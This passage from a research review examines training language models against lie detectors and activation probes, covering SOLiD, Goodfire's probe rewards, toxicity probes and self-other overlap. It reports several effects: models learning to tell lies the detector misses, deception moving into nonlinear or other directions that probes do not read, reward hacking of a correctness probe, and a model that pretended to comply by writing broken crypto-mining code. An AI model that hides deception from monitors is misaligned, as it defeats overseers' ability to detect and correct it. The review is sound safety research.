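| None | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

GRPO produced a model that was more honest than the original when the detector was accurate, but one that lied almost all the time when the detector was weak. The share of lies jumped above 85% once the detector's true positive rate (TPR) fell below roughly 70–75%. With DPO, the share rose gradually as the TPR fell and stayed under 25% at realistic TPRs.

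It helps to compare these rates with the labels. If the detector has a TPR of t, the simulated raters choose the lie in a share

0.73(1 − t) + 0.12t

of the pairs. This is about 30% at a TPR of 70% and 15% at a TPR of 95%. A model that merely copied these proportions would lie in 30% of its answers in the first case and 15% in the second. DPO stayed fairly close to this pattern. At a TPR of 70%, GRPO produced a model that lied in the great majority of its answers, although the raters had preferred the truth in 70% of the pairs.

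Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. With GRPO, the model generates eight answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. If one style of lie scores well, training can reinforce it, and the model can then generate variations. With DPO, the model trains on only one fixed pair of answers for each prompt, which makes it hard to learn why one lie was flagged and another was not.

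### Why lying paid when it should not have

If the detector missed lies at random, lying would get an average reward of 2 − 3t, as calculated earlier. That would exceed the reward for telling the truth only if t, the TPR, were below one third.

A small correction is needed because the reward model learns from the raters' choices, not the rewards themselves. If it could not distinguish the lies the detector would flag from those it would miss, it would score lies above the truth only when raters chose the lie in more than half of the pairs. According to the formula for the share of lies chosen, this happens when the TPR is below about 38%.

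Either way, at a TPR of 60% or 70%, a model that lied indiscriminately should have lost reward. The GRPO models lied anyway, so they had probably learned which lies the detector missed. Cundy and Gleave's check of the models' answers supports this. At the threshold they had used for labelling, the detector missed nearly all of the lies, although it had caught most of those in the data set. This is obfuscation, even though the models changed only their wording.

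The reward model must have learned the difference first, since it was the only link between the detector and the model in training. Cundy and Gleave tested this with a second reward model that learned to predict each answer's reward directly. When the detector's true positive rate (TPR, the share of lies it catches) was about 60%, this second model recognised about 70% of the undetected lies as undetected. At a TPR of 88%, it recognised only about 35%.

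This is likely because an accurate detector leaves few undetected lies to learn from. Of the 58,500 lies in the training data, about 5,850 go undetected at a TPR of 90% and only about 585 at 99%. A high TPR lowers the average reward for lying and makes the detector's remaining gaps harder to find. This protection may weaken as reward models improve, since the second reward model learned the gaps more efficiently than the ordinary one, and with it the policy needed a more accurate detector before it became honest.

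The detector still scored many of the lies told by the model trained at a TPR of 57% well above truthful answers, though below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught them but caused more false alarms. A developer would have to know that the model had adapted before choosing to lower the threshold.

Random checks would not have this weakness, because they would catch every style of lie equally often. Cundy and Gleave compare how many careful labels the two approaches need. If half of 120,000 answers are lies and the detector has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%, SOLiD needs about 54,600 labels, including those for fitting the detector. The same number of random checks would catch about 45% of the lies, which is already enough to remove the incentive to lie. The detector therefore has no clear advantage in their main setting.

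The detector gains an advantage over random checks when lies are rare. If only a tenth of the answers are lies, a cheaper detector fitted on 300 of them needs about 18,000 careful labels in total. That many random checks would catch only 15% of the lies, too few to deter a model, while the detector would still catch 80%. Most deployed models probably lie in far fewer than half of their answers, so this is the more realistic case. But the advantage lasts only if the model does not learn to tell the lies that the detector misses.

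### How far the model may move

GRPO also used KL regularisation towards the reference model, with strength set by a coefficient β. At a TPR of about 70%, about 90% of the answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and the share of lies fell towards zero as β increased.

At a TPR of about 90%, β made much less difference. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the model stayed honest because the reward model had not learned to recognise undetected lies. At the lower TPR, much of the honesty came from the penalty, which held the policy close to a reference model that was already fairly honest. DPO models lied in fewer than 10% of their answers at a TPR of about 90%, even with almost no penalty.

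A very weak penalty also spoiled the text. At a β of 0.001, all the answers followed a single template with a few details filled in, so a developer who read them would notice that something had gone wrong. At the default β of 0.1, the answers were varied and fluent, with no such obvious sign of a problem.

Cundy and Gleave recommend four precautions for anyone who trains with a lie detector:

- use a detector with a TPR above 90% on the relevant kind of data;
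- prefer algorithms such as DPO that leave the model little room to explore;
- regularise strongly towards a trusted, honest reference model;
- keep separate monitors out of training to check whether the model has adapted.

Some of this advice may be hard to follow, because GRPO and similar algorithms usually train better models than DPO, and Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models use ever smaller values of β. Their experiment also leaves out usefulness. The answers in each pair differ only in honesty, but in practice a rater might prefer a dishonest answer because it is clearer or solves more of the problem.

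### Larger models

Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and on Qwen models with up to 32 billion. Like Cundy and Gleave, most of the team work at FAR.AI, so this is not an independent replication. They adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every model moved about the same distance from its reference model. They measured undetected deception, the share of all answers that were deceptive and that the detector missed at a fixed threshold.

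At a TPR of 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The trend had strong statistical support at TPRs of 80% and above, although the largest model had only one training run per setting. Lower TPRs again led to more deception, but the change was more gradual than in the 2025 experiment.

The larger models were more honest before training, so these figures don't show that training with a detector works better on larger models. The smallest models initially deceived in around 80% of their answers and the largest in fewer than 20%. If the largest Llama model started below 20% and still told undetected lies in 14% of its answers after training, its overall deception rate fell by at most about 6 percentage points.

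Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted a regression across their runs and found that the reference model's own deception rate and the reward model's preference for undetected lies usually contributed about equally to the final result. At TPRs of 80% or less, larger reward models preferred undetected lies more strongly, as Cundy and Gleave had feared, but the larger models also started out more honest, which outweighed this effect. A larger model that started out less honest might not show the same trend.

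They also found that the original grading had missed many deceptions. Cundy and Gleave had asked GPT-4o to classify each answer as truthful or deceptive. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave it stricter instructions and added a third category for ambiguous answers. The table shows how much this changed the results for Llama-3.1-8B when the detector had a TPR of 70%.

| Stage | Deceptive, original judge | Deceptive, stricter judge |
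|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.5% | 30.0% |
| Reference model | 39.0% | 47.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 57.5% | 74.0% |

The judges disagreed on 33 of the final model's 200 answers. A human annotator who saw neither verdict agreed with the stricter judge on 28 of them. Many of the answers misled by leaving out or playing down the damaging fact. Training had thus moved the model towards deceptions that the first judge also tended to miss, so the 2025 figures for dishonest models are probably too low. The 8% figure for the honest model may also be too low, but nobody has rejudged that model's answers.

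Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested whether the trained models had gained an advantage because the probes read the original model's activations. They fitted new probes to the activations of the trained 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models and measured undetected deception again. The results matched the earlier ones within the margin of error at every TPR, so the trained models had gained no such advantage. The new probes also failed to detect the lies that the old ones had missed, at least when fitted to the same examples.

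One version of the scheme gives every flagged answer a reward of −1, so no careful rater has to review it. Honest answers flagged by mistake then receive the same penalty as lies. Cundy and Gleave saw one model trained this way become much more deceptive at a TPR of 95%, and suspected that the false alarms had helped it learn how the detector worked. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not find this effect, even when the detector wrongly flagged about half of the honest answers. They suggest that clearly honest answers may still have earned more on average than borderline ones, but they did not test this.

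### Lies that nobody asked for

The TPRs in these experiments were measured on lies that researchers asked a model to write. To see whether the detector also catches unprompted lies, Hollinsworth and colleagues collected answers from two Llama models and separated the lies told after an instruction to deceive from those told without one. Unprompted lies were a small minority, 271 of 2,979 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 122 of 2,928 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

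The detector flagged only 9% of the smaller model's unprompted lies and 2% of the larger model's. A comparison that does not depend on the threshold gave similar results. Unprompted lies scored higher than truthful answers to the same questions between 53% and 72% of the time, depending on the model and the detector's training data, where guessing would give 50%. For instructed lies, the figure was between 90% and 100%.

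At these detection rates, the SOLiD rewards would encourage lying. By the formula 2 − 3t, an unprompted lie would earn 1.73 on average at a TPR of 9% and 1.94 at a TPR of 2%, compared with 1 for the truth. A detector could therefore meet the recommended TPR of 90% on its test data while the rewards still favoured unprompted lies.

Hollinsworth and colleagues do not think this is strong evidence that the detector is broken. The lies it missed were subtle, and several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. A strict judge may have labeled as deceptive some answers that many readers would accept. But subtle lies are also the ones cheap raters are most likely to miss. The gap also resembles the one Cooney and colleagues found between prompted lies and lies that came from training.

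Detectors also raised more false alarms on unfamiliar data. Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted some detectors on MASK, a benchmark in which prompts press a model to contradict facts, and used them to label DolusChat. The trained models were about as honest as before when the TPR was high. On Qwen models, however, a detector with a TPR of 90% flagged more than 30% of the truthful answers. Detectors fitted on other models' text raised many false alarms on the trained model's own writing. The researchers conclude that a detector's training data must cover the kind of text it will label, and they consider this requirement probably the most important obstacle to using the method.

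### Probe scores as rewards for correcting errors

Goodfire, the interpretability company whose essay started the dispute over training on internals, has reported a more favourable result. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probe scores as RL rewards to make Gemma 3 12B hallucinate less, meaning present fewer false claims as fact. A model that hallucinates may be mistaken rather than lying, so the experiment tests whether training on probe scores can make a model more accurate, not whether it can stop deception.

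The researchers had Gemma write long answers to questions about subjects such as biography, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, picked out the factual claims and checked them. The researchers fitted two probes to these labels, one that locates claims in the text and one that estimates whether each claim is false. They used the probes to decide where the model should reconsider what it had written.

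When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma chose whether to keep, retract or correct it, then wrote a short passage carrying out that choice. Two more probes scored retractions and corrections. The reward was the relevant probe's score multiplied by the original Gemma's ratings of the passage's readability and relevance. These two probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the passage, so, as with SOLiD, the trained model could improve its score only by writing different text.

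The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but most of it depends on running the probes after training as well:

- 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 points came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made its later claims more accurate.
- 13 points came from retracting or correcting the false claims themselves.

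The last two parts do not come from training alone, because the untrained model achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same probes and inserted corrections. Without any probes running, the trained model hallucinated only 10% less than the original. It made about as many checkable claims per answer (63.4, compared with 63.6), so the improvement did not come from saying less. Although the reward applied only to how the model handled flagged claims, learning to correct mistakes seems to have made it slightly less likely to make them.

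Prasad and colleagues then tested whether the probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. Training had pushed up the reward probes' scores, but these probes still identified successful corrections and retractions about as well as they had on the original model. The researchers made this comparison on only one trained model. The probes that locate and flag false claims, which were not part of the reward, also remained useful. Depending on how the researchers used the corrections, 85–88% of the flags were right, and the probes caught 56–61% of the hallucinations.

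Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* post presents this as evidence that changing the model's behaviour was easier than changing its representations. But the reward probes never read the trained model's activations during training, so nothing rewarded the model for changing how it represented false claims. The result shows that probes can still work after this kind of training, but not that they would if training could raise the reward by altering the activations they read. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further optimisation might teach a model to evade the frozen copy, and Goodfire describes the finding as "only a first data point".

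Prasad and colleagues' model also had less incentive to lie than the models in SOLiD. Cundy and Gleave's raters gave an undetected lie twice the reward of the truth, while Prasad and colleagues' reward favoured a false correction only where the probes misjudged it. Their experiment did not test the stronger incentive to lie that a model would have if its users preferred confident falsehoods.

There are reasons to wait for independent tests. Goodfire sells a platform for designing models with interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such training works. Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and judged the final results, so its consistent errors could have counted as improvements. The researchers checked many of its labels by hand to reduce this risk. They estimate that rewards for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000 with Gemini,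 compared with about $3,800 with the probes, so developers might want to use probes even if they were somewhat less reliable.

### A probe that reads the model in training

A probe reward failed in a student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026). Yeung and Ramaswamy trained a half-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle about combining a few numbers to reach a target. They fitted a linear probe that predicted whether the model's answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.98. When they used the probe only to pick the best of 16 answers, accuracy rose by 12 percentage points.

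They then used the same probe's score as the RL reward, with the probe reading the activations of the model being trained. Accuracy fell by 25 points in a model already trained on the puzzle with RL, and by 22 points in one with only ordinary fine-tuning. The models had learned to produce stylistic features that correlated with correct answers in the probe's training data.

The contrast with Goodfire's result suggests that a frozen copy may help, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to establish this. Yeung and Ramaswamy used a far smaller model, a simpler probe and no other source of reward. A frozen copy also would not stop a model from exploiting stylistic features through its text alone. Their probe measured correctness, so the result applies to honesty only by analogy.

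Accuracy did not collapse when the reward was the probe's score multiplied by the result of a program that checks the arithmetic. A wrong answer then received little reward, even if the probe gave it a high score. This remedy requires a reliable check on every answer, but developers usually want an honesty probe because they have no such check.

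## Could deception move to features that no probe reads?

A lower score on an honesty probe may mean that the model has become honest, or that it still misleads people in a way the probe misses. Suppose a shop's AI assistant has learned to tell customers that a faulty heater is safe, and a developer trains it against a probe until these answers get low scores. The assistant may now admit the fault. It may word the lie differently, as the dishonest models in Cundy and Gleave's experiments did. It may tell the same lie, with the evidence of deception moved to features that the probe doesn't read. Or it may have come to represent the heater as safe, in which case it gives a false answer without lying.

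The table shows what a developer could learn from three later checks. A plain question is one that the model has no reason to lie about and that the developer already knows the answer to.

| What training did | New linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Questions with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the model honest | No lies to find | No lies to find | True answers, even under pressure to lie |
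| Changed the wording of the lies | Finds them if its training data include the new wording | The same | True when asked plainly, misleading under pressure |
| Shifted the activations or moved the evidence to another direction | Finds the lies | Finds the lies | True when asked plainly, false under pressure |
| Put the evidence in a nonlinear form | Misses the lies | May find them | True when asked plainly, false under pressure |
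| Changed what the model believes | No lies to find | No lies to find | False even when asked plainly |

The last column is the most useful, but it requires someone who knows the answers. If nobody knows whether the heater is safe, no check in the table can distinguish an honest model from one that has adopted a convenient false belief.

### Shifted and nonlinear representations

A uniform shift in activations is the easiest change to undo. If training moves every activation by the same amount against the probe's direction w, all the scores fall equally. Lies then fall below the old threshold but still score higher than honest answers, so the AUROC stays the same and lowering the threshold restores the detector.

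*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found this kind of shift in models trained against frozen probes for harmful content. The probe loss fell to zero, but the models still complied with many harmful requests. Activations for harmful and harmless answers had both moved to the harmless side of the probe's boundary, but new linear probes could still separate them, with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.90 on the two models tested, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training.

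The evidence that a probe reads can also remain in other directions. Jayabahu removed one direction from a model's activations and found that refitted probes produced the same pattern of readings as before.

Deception is harder to detect if the model represents it nonlinearly. Suppose two entries of an activation are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when the model is honest, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when it lies. A linear probe with weights a and b gives honest answers scores of a + b and −(a + b), and lies scores of a − b and −(a − b). If the four cases are equally common, the probe's AUROC is 0.5 for any choice of a and b, so it ranks lies against honest answers no better than chance. A probe that multiplies the two entries separates lies from honest answers perfectly. The model's later layers could do the same.

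Optimisation can defeat monitors that read activations, but it may not defeat every kind at once. In the thread under *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda points out that nonlinear probes might still work where linear ones fail. If all probes fail, activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, might still work. He also thinks that probes for other concepts might still work.

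### When the lie becomes a belief

A model that comes to believe the heater is safe is no longer lying by the definition used here, but the customer is no better off. Changing the model's belief could even be the easiest way to lower the training loss if raters reward reassuring answers and a probe penalises only the insincere ones.

This is limited by the fact that false beliefs can make a model worse at its work. The post *training on interpretability probes is bad in proportion to* argues that the danger of such training depends largely on how far a model can obscure the relevant features without impairing its own thinking. An agent that hides a bug from its user has to keep track of where the bug is, so it can't easily lose the true belief. But an assistant that only answers customers' questions about a heater may never need to know that the heater is faulty.

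A small case from Yeung and Ramaswamy suggests that a model's internal judgement can closely follow what it writes. Their arithmetic model often gave several answers to the same puzzle, and in 490 attempts it began with a correct equation and ended with a wrong one. In those attempts, a probe for correctness averaged 0.856 at the first answer and 0.154 at the last, compared with 0.088 at the last answer in attempts that began and ended wrong. As far as this probe could tell, the model retained no information that its earlier answer had been better, so a lie detector would have had nothing to find. The model had not yet been trained against a probe, and it was probably confused rather than deceptive.

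### The toxicity experiments

Wehner and Fritz measured how training affects three sets of probes: those used in training, held-out ones, and new ones fitted afterwards. They studied toxicity in Gemma-3-1B, using a version without alignment training because the aligned one rarely writes toxic text. The model replied to toxic comments from a public collection of online discussions. A text classifier rated each reply from 0 to 1, and replies at 0.5 or above counted as toxic.

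Each probe was a linear classifier fitted to 500 of these replies. It read the activations at layer 20, averaged over the words of the reply. Wehner and Fritz then used the probes in two kinds of training.

For preference training, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. The reply that the probe rated least toxic became the preferred one, the reply it rated most toxic became the rejected one, and DPO trained the model on these pairs. No gradient passed through the probe. In the baseline, the text classifier rated the replies instead. A third version averaged the ratings of ten probes.

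The supervised version instead aims to learn from unfiltered text without picking up its toxicity. The model learned to predict 10,000 comments from the collection, and the loss included the probe's average toxicity estimate for each batch as a penalty. Gradients passed through the frozen probe. The ten-probe version cycled through the probes one at a time.

Before training, 22% to 23% of the model's replies were toxic. The table gives the results afterwards, with AUROCs for each set of probes.

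| Training | Toxic replies | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

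Preference training with probes reduced toxicity almost as much as training with the text classifier, and probes worked better afterwards. Wehner and Fritz had not expected this. They suggest that training rewards the model for preserving the features that the probe reads, since the model has to tell preferred replies from rejected ones by their probe scores. This explanation is doubtful, because DPO's loss contains only the probabilities of the two replies, not their probe scores, and so doesn't directly reward the model for keeping those features. The probe and the classifier may instead have selected different kinds of reply.

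The supervised penalty had very little effect. The difference between 38% and 35% is three of the 100 replies in the test, which could easily be chance. In a separate comparison of ten-probe methods, raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 1,000 lowered toxicity only from 37% to 34%. The rest of the loss rewarded the model for predicting toxic comments, so it conflicted with the penalty.

Wehner and Fritz conclude that refitting restores a probe's accuracy after training. The supervised results support this, since the probe used in training scored 0.942 and new probes scored 0.973. The preference results don't, because new probes did slightly worse than held-out ones after training with probes and much worse after training with the text classifier. A new probe should do at least as well as an old one if it has enough data, so the low figures may reflect noise or a shortage of toxic replies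 to learn from. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition only once and warn that the results are noisy.

Wehner and Fritz also conclude that using several probes adds little. Ten probes lowered toxicity no further than one did. In preference training, however, held-out probes had an AUROC of 0.994 when training used ten probes and 0.938 when it used one, so using ten closed about 90% of the gap to a perfect score. They think refitting makes this benefit unnecessary, but their own preference results only weakly support that.

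The angles between probes help explain what an ensemble can do. Ten probes fitted to different samples of the same data had an average pairwise cosine of only 0.25. If each weight vector has length 1, moving an activation one unit against one probe lowers another probe's score by only 0.25 on average. Moving it one unit against the average of all ten would lower an eleventh probe's score by 0.44, assuming the eleventh has the same cosine with each of the others. Adding more probes cannot raise this figure above 0.5.

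Training against an ensemble therefore acts more strongly on whatever the probes have in common. If that shared part produces the behaviour, the training is more likely to work. But it will also lower the scores of held-out probes, which makes them a less independent check.

### Why toxicity is an easier case

Toxicity is visible in the text, so Wehner and Fritz could label the trained model's new replies with the same classifier as before, fit new probes to them, and check whether toxicity had fallen. To refit an honesty probe, a developer needs examples of the lies the model tells now. If training has changed those lies, a collection of old ones may not contain anything like them.

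Toxic text is also hard to write without leaving evidence in the activations, because it contains toxic words and a model's activations carry information about the words it is processing. A new probe can use that information no matter how the model has changed internally. The same applies to harmful content. In one example from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a trained model answered a request about making a bomb with a dessert recipe, and a new harmfulness probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". A lie doesn't necessarily leave this kind of evidence, because the same sentence can be a lie in one case and an honest mistake in another.

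Probes may not be needed when a model's output is enough to show whether it cheated. In the post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a small model learned to exploit a bug planted in the program that graded its arithmetic. Linear probes detected the exploit almost perfectly, but so did simple checks of the output, such as string matching.

Wehner and Fritz did not expect probes to beat a text classifier on toxicity. They expect probes to have a larger advantage on deception, where checks of the output fail. That is plausible, but in those cases a developer would also struggle to confirm that the training had worked. Even in their toxicity experiment, Wehner and Fritz could not tell whether preference training had removed the toxic reasoning or only the toxic words.

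### Training a model to lie detectably

If training can make deception harder to read, perhaps it can also make deception easier to read. *Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique*, a 2025 post, tried this on Llama 3.1 8B. It used code from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues to fit a linear probe to role-played scenes in which the model had a reason to lie. The probe also worked well on answers written under instructions to be honest or dishonest, and fairly well on another set of prompted lies, but it failed on the insider-trading scenarios.

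The author then fine-tuned the model to lower the probe's classification error. This loss pushed the scores of deceptive text up and those of honest text down, whereas a penalty on the probe's score pushes the scores of deceptive text down. A KL term kept the model close to the original. In earlier attempts without that term, the model quickly lost the ability to write coherent text.

After training, the probe detected deception better in held-out role-played scenes but worse in the other kinds of deception. Training had apparently strengthened a feature that marks lies in the role-play data but not elsewhere. That feature could be a real aspect of deception that is rare in the other datasets, or an accident of how the scenes were written. The author gives odds of five to one that it is an accident.

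Some of the damage came from training too many parameters for the size of the data set. The first version used LoRA adapters of rank 64. Halving the rank kept the improvement on role-play and recovered some, but never all, of the lost performance on other lies.

This is one informal experiment on one model, which the author ran mainly to learn the methods. Still, it suggests that training can make a probe less reliable even without pressure to hide deception. The loss rewarded the model for making deception readable, but the probe became less reliable outside its training data. A developer who tested it only on role-play would have concluded that it had improved.

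*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that fine-tuning five models on incorrect answers made honest and dishonest conditions easier to separate. The best AUROCs were between 0.725 and 0.838 before fine-tuning and rose by 0.162 to 0.275. In four of the models, the new probes also worked almost perfectly on a second set of questions. But according to the paper, the probes may be detecting traces of the fine-tuning rather than a stronger representation of honesty.

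### Does repeated refitting destroy the evidence?

Nanda and one of his readers disagreed about whether a model that has shifted its representations once is more likely to become unreadable in the next round. Each round has three possible outcomes: the model becomes honest (x), it shifts its representations but a new probe works (y), or no new probe works (z).

Nanda's worry doesn't depend on the answer, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose every round ends in x with a probability of 20%, in y with 75% and in z with 5%, regardless of what happened before. A developer with a frozen probe stops after one round, because the probe no longer gives a useful signal. The model is then honest in 20% of cases and unreadable in 5%. A developer who refits the probe after every y and trains again will continue until the result is x or z. The chance of ending in z is

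0.05 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 20%,

and the chance of ending in x is 80%.

Refitting makes both honesty and the loss of the probes four times as likely. This fits Nanda's view that refreshed probes would be both more effective and more dangerous. Repeated rounds add to the total risk even if the odds in each round stay the same, and the reader may be right that they do. If the pressure also accumulates, as Nanda believes, the risk is higher still.

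*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* gives the best evidence so far on these odds in practice. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B against honesty probes at 16 layers, with gradients passing through the probes. After every model update, they continued training the probes on the new activations. Apart from a KL term, the probes were the only training signal, so unlike Cundy and Gleave's models, this one got no reward for lying.

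Honesty was measured on 100 questions from MASK, in which a model is asked plainly what it believes and then pressed to say otherwise. The score is the share of answers under pressure that do not contradict the stated belief. It rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe per layer, and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes at each layer, any of which could flag an answer. Sets of nonlinear probes reached 0.70. The answers stayed coherent. When asked for an article proving that Tyrannosaurus rex never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers, while a trained one replied that the claim was false.

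These gains are probably somewhat overstated. The researchers saved up to 30 versions of each model during training and reported the one with the highest honesty score on the same 100 questions, provided it kept at least 95% of its general ability. With 100 questions, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05, so the highest-scoring version will tend to look better than it is. They also reported the failure of frozen probes only for harmful content, which leaves open whether refitting was necessary for honesty.

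A change of belief could also raise the MASK score, because a model that came to believe the Earth was flat would not contradict its beliefs by saying so. This probably did not happen on a large scale, because the models kept their general knowledge and, in three published examples, still gave the true answer when asked plainly.

Linear probes still worked well after this training by the paper's main measure. New probes separated honest from dishonest answers with AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before. But these answers came from a fixed collection written under instructions to deceive. The result shows that the trained model still distinguishes such lies when it reads them, but it may not distinguish lies that it writes itself. On MASK, which tests lies told under pressure, new probes reached 0.69 to 0.72. Probes on the original model had reached only 0.73, so linear probes were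 already poor at detecting these lies.

In the harmful-content experiments, the linear probes' directions rotated by up to about 90 degrees as the researchers refitted them, so later probes could be almost orthogonal to the first. Some of that rotation may mean little, since Wehner and Fritz's toxicity probes were about 75 degrees apart on average without any training against them. New linear probes still worked about as well whether training had used refitted or frozen probes. However, some later layers became harder to read when the researchers replaced the probe with one fitted from scratch after every update.

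That last detail fits Nanda's prediction, but the effect is small. The paper is good evidence that training against refitted probes does not quickly make a property unreadable. However, training lasted only 50 updates for harmful content and 30 for honesty, and Nanda claims that probes will fail eventually. That failure would be more likely if training also rewarded the model for undetected lies.

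The same experiments show how penalizing one property can increase another. Training against a probe for harmful content made one model less dangerous partly by making it deceptive. The models trained against harmfulness probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Many of their answers were broken text or harmless reinterpretations, and others only pretended to comply. The deceptive model announced a script for secretly mining cryptocurrency on someone else's computer, then wrote code that could not do it.

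### Rewards without gradients

A guess in the thread under Nanda's post is that RL rewards would damage more probes than gradients do, and there is some logic to it. With gradients, the easiest way to lower the score is to move along w, which may affect little else. The model can only respond to a reward by repeating whatever happened to score well, and that may also get past other probes.

The existing results don't settle the question. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' follow-up to Cundy and Gleave's experiments, the detector again affected only the labels, and new probes fitted to the trained models missed the same lies as the old ones. This fits the guess, but the new probes learned from the same examples as the old ones and may have missed the same lies for that reason. In the toxicity experiments, the supervised penalty passed gradients through a single probe and lowered that probe's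 AUROC by 0.032, compared with 0.010 for the held-out probes. One would expect gradients to cause such narrow damage. But preference training, which used no such gradients, left all the probes working well.

Yeung and Ramaswamy found a more specific effect after using their correctness probe as a reward. Before this training, steering the model along the probe's direction changed its accuracy no more than steering along a random one. Afterwards, steering along the probe's direction raised accuracy by 8 percentage points more than steering along a random one. A second direction, also correlated with correctness but almost orthogonal to the first, still had no clear effect. Contrary to the guess, then, the training seems to have changed the effect of the direction used for the reward but not that of the other. The evidence is weak, because one of their earlier tests had produced a gap of 7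 points that they attributed to chance.

A fair test would train two copies of a model against the same probe, one with gradients and one with rewards, until the probe's score had fallen equally in both. Researchers could then compare how well held-out probes still detected each copy's lies.

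## Can honesty be trained through activations without a detector in the loss?

A developer can change a model's activations during training without scoring them for honesty. Representation rerouting (RR), the method used in circuit breakers, works this way, so similar methods are closer to that precedent than a probe penalty is. Because the loss contains no honesty score, training cannot succeed by improving the score while the model continues to lie.

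The most direct test of the precedent would be to put lies in RR's circuit breaker set and measure whether the model became more honest. No published experiment appears to have done this. Le and colleagues applied RR to models that hid an ability behind a password, but they used it to make the ability harder to recover. Sheshadri and colleagues used latent adversarial training (LAT) on models with hidden backdoors, but they measured how harmful the answers were, not whether the models lied. More useful evidence comes from other methods, one of which targets deception.

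### Self-other overlap

*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana et al., 2024) trains a model to represent itself and others in similar ways. The idea comes from neuroscience research, which found that unusually altruistic people show more overlap between their brain responses to their own distress and to other people's. To deceive someone, the model must give them an answer it would not give itself. If it processed their question as it would its own, it should give them the true answer too.

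Training uses pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they are about. In one, "you" intend to steal an item and have to recommend a room to yourself. In the other, Bob intends to steal it and the model has to recommend a room to him. The loss is the mean squared error between the two activations,

(1/n) ‖a_self − a_other‖²,

where n is the number of entries. If a_self is (3, 4) and a_other is (1, 0), the loss is (2² + 4²)/2 = 10. It falls to zero when the two are equal, for example if both become (2, 2).

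Representation rerouting (RR) moves an activation away from its old state without specifying where it should end up. Self-other overlap specifies a target, which is roughly the state the model is in when it has nobody to deceive. But its loss is symmetric, so training can also move the "self" activation towards the "Bob" one. In the language-model experiments, the loss also had no second term to preserve the model's general ability.

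Carauleanu and colleagues applied the loss to the output of the attention block at one layer in each of three models. In the main test, the model plays a character who wants to steal an expensive object, and a burglar asks which room that object is in. Recommending the room with the cheap object counts as deception. The rooms and objects in the test did not appear in training. Two further tests used different scenarios, a treasure hunt and an escape room. The table shows the share of deceptive answers before and after training.

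| | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 27 billion | CalmeRys, 78 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar | 73.6% → 17.3% | 100% → 9.4% | 100% → 2.7% |
| Treasure hunt | 100% → 99.7% | 100% → 0% | 99.6% → 0% |
| Escape room | 98.8% → 59.2% | 98.8% → 6.6% | 100% → 0.5% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.26 → 7.30 | 8.81 → 8.40 | 8.96 → 8.50 |

A prompt asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. A model that picked rooms at random would deceive about half the time, so the larger models' low deception rates show that they consistently favored the true answer. The models also still distinguished their own beliefs from Bob's. When they and Bob had seen an object in different places, they correctly reported where Bob thought it was in at least 95% of cases.

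This is still a very narrow kind of deception. The models chose between two rooms in a story that gave them a reason to mislead a burglar, so they may have been role-playing. The result also seems to depend on details of the test, since the conference abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* gives Mistral's deception rate as 95.2% before training and 15.9% after.

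It is also unclear whether overlap made the models honest. In Gemma, deception fell by 91 percentage points while the average distance between "self" and "other" activations in the MLP blocks (the other main part of each layer) stayed at 0.527. The researchers then measured the attention blocks, where the distance had fallen from 11 to 7.67. *Artificial Empathy* (2026), which proposes a more formal approach partly inspired by this one, criticises the method for being driven mainly by intuition and for depending on correctly locating the representations of self and other.

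The language-model training didn't reward lying, but a second experiment rewarded deception. In a two-dimensional simulation, a blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal, while a red agent doesn't know and tends to follow the blue one. The researchers first trained the blue agent with a reward for luring the red one to the false landmark. They then kept this reward and added the overlap loss, along with a term that held the agent's movements close to those of the deceptive version. The agent ended up behaving much more like one that had never had a reason to deceive.

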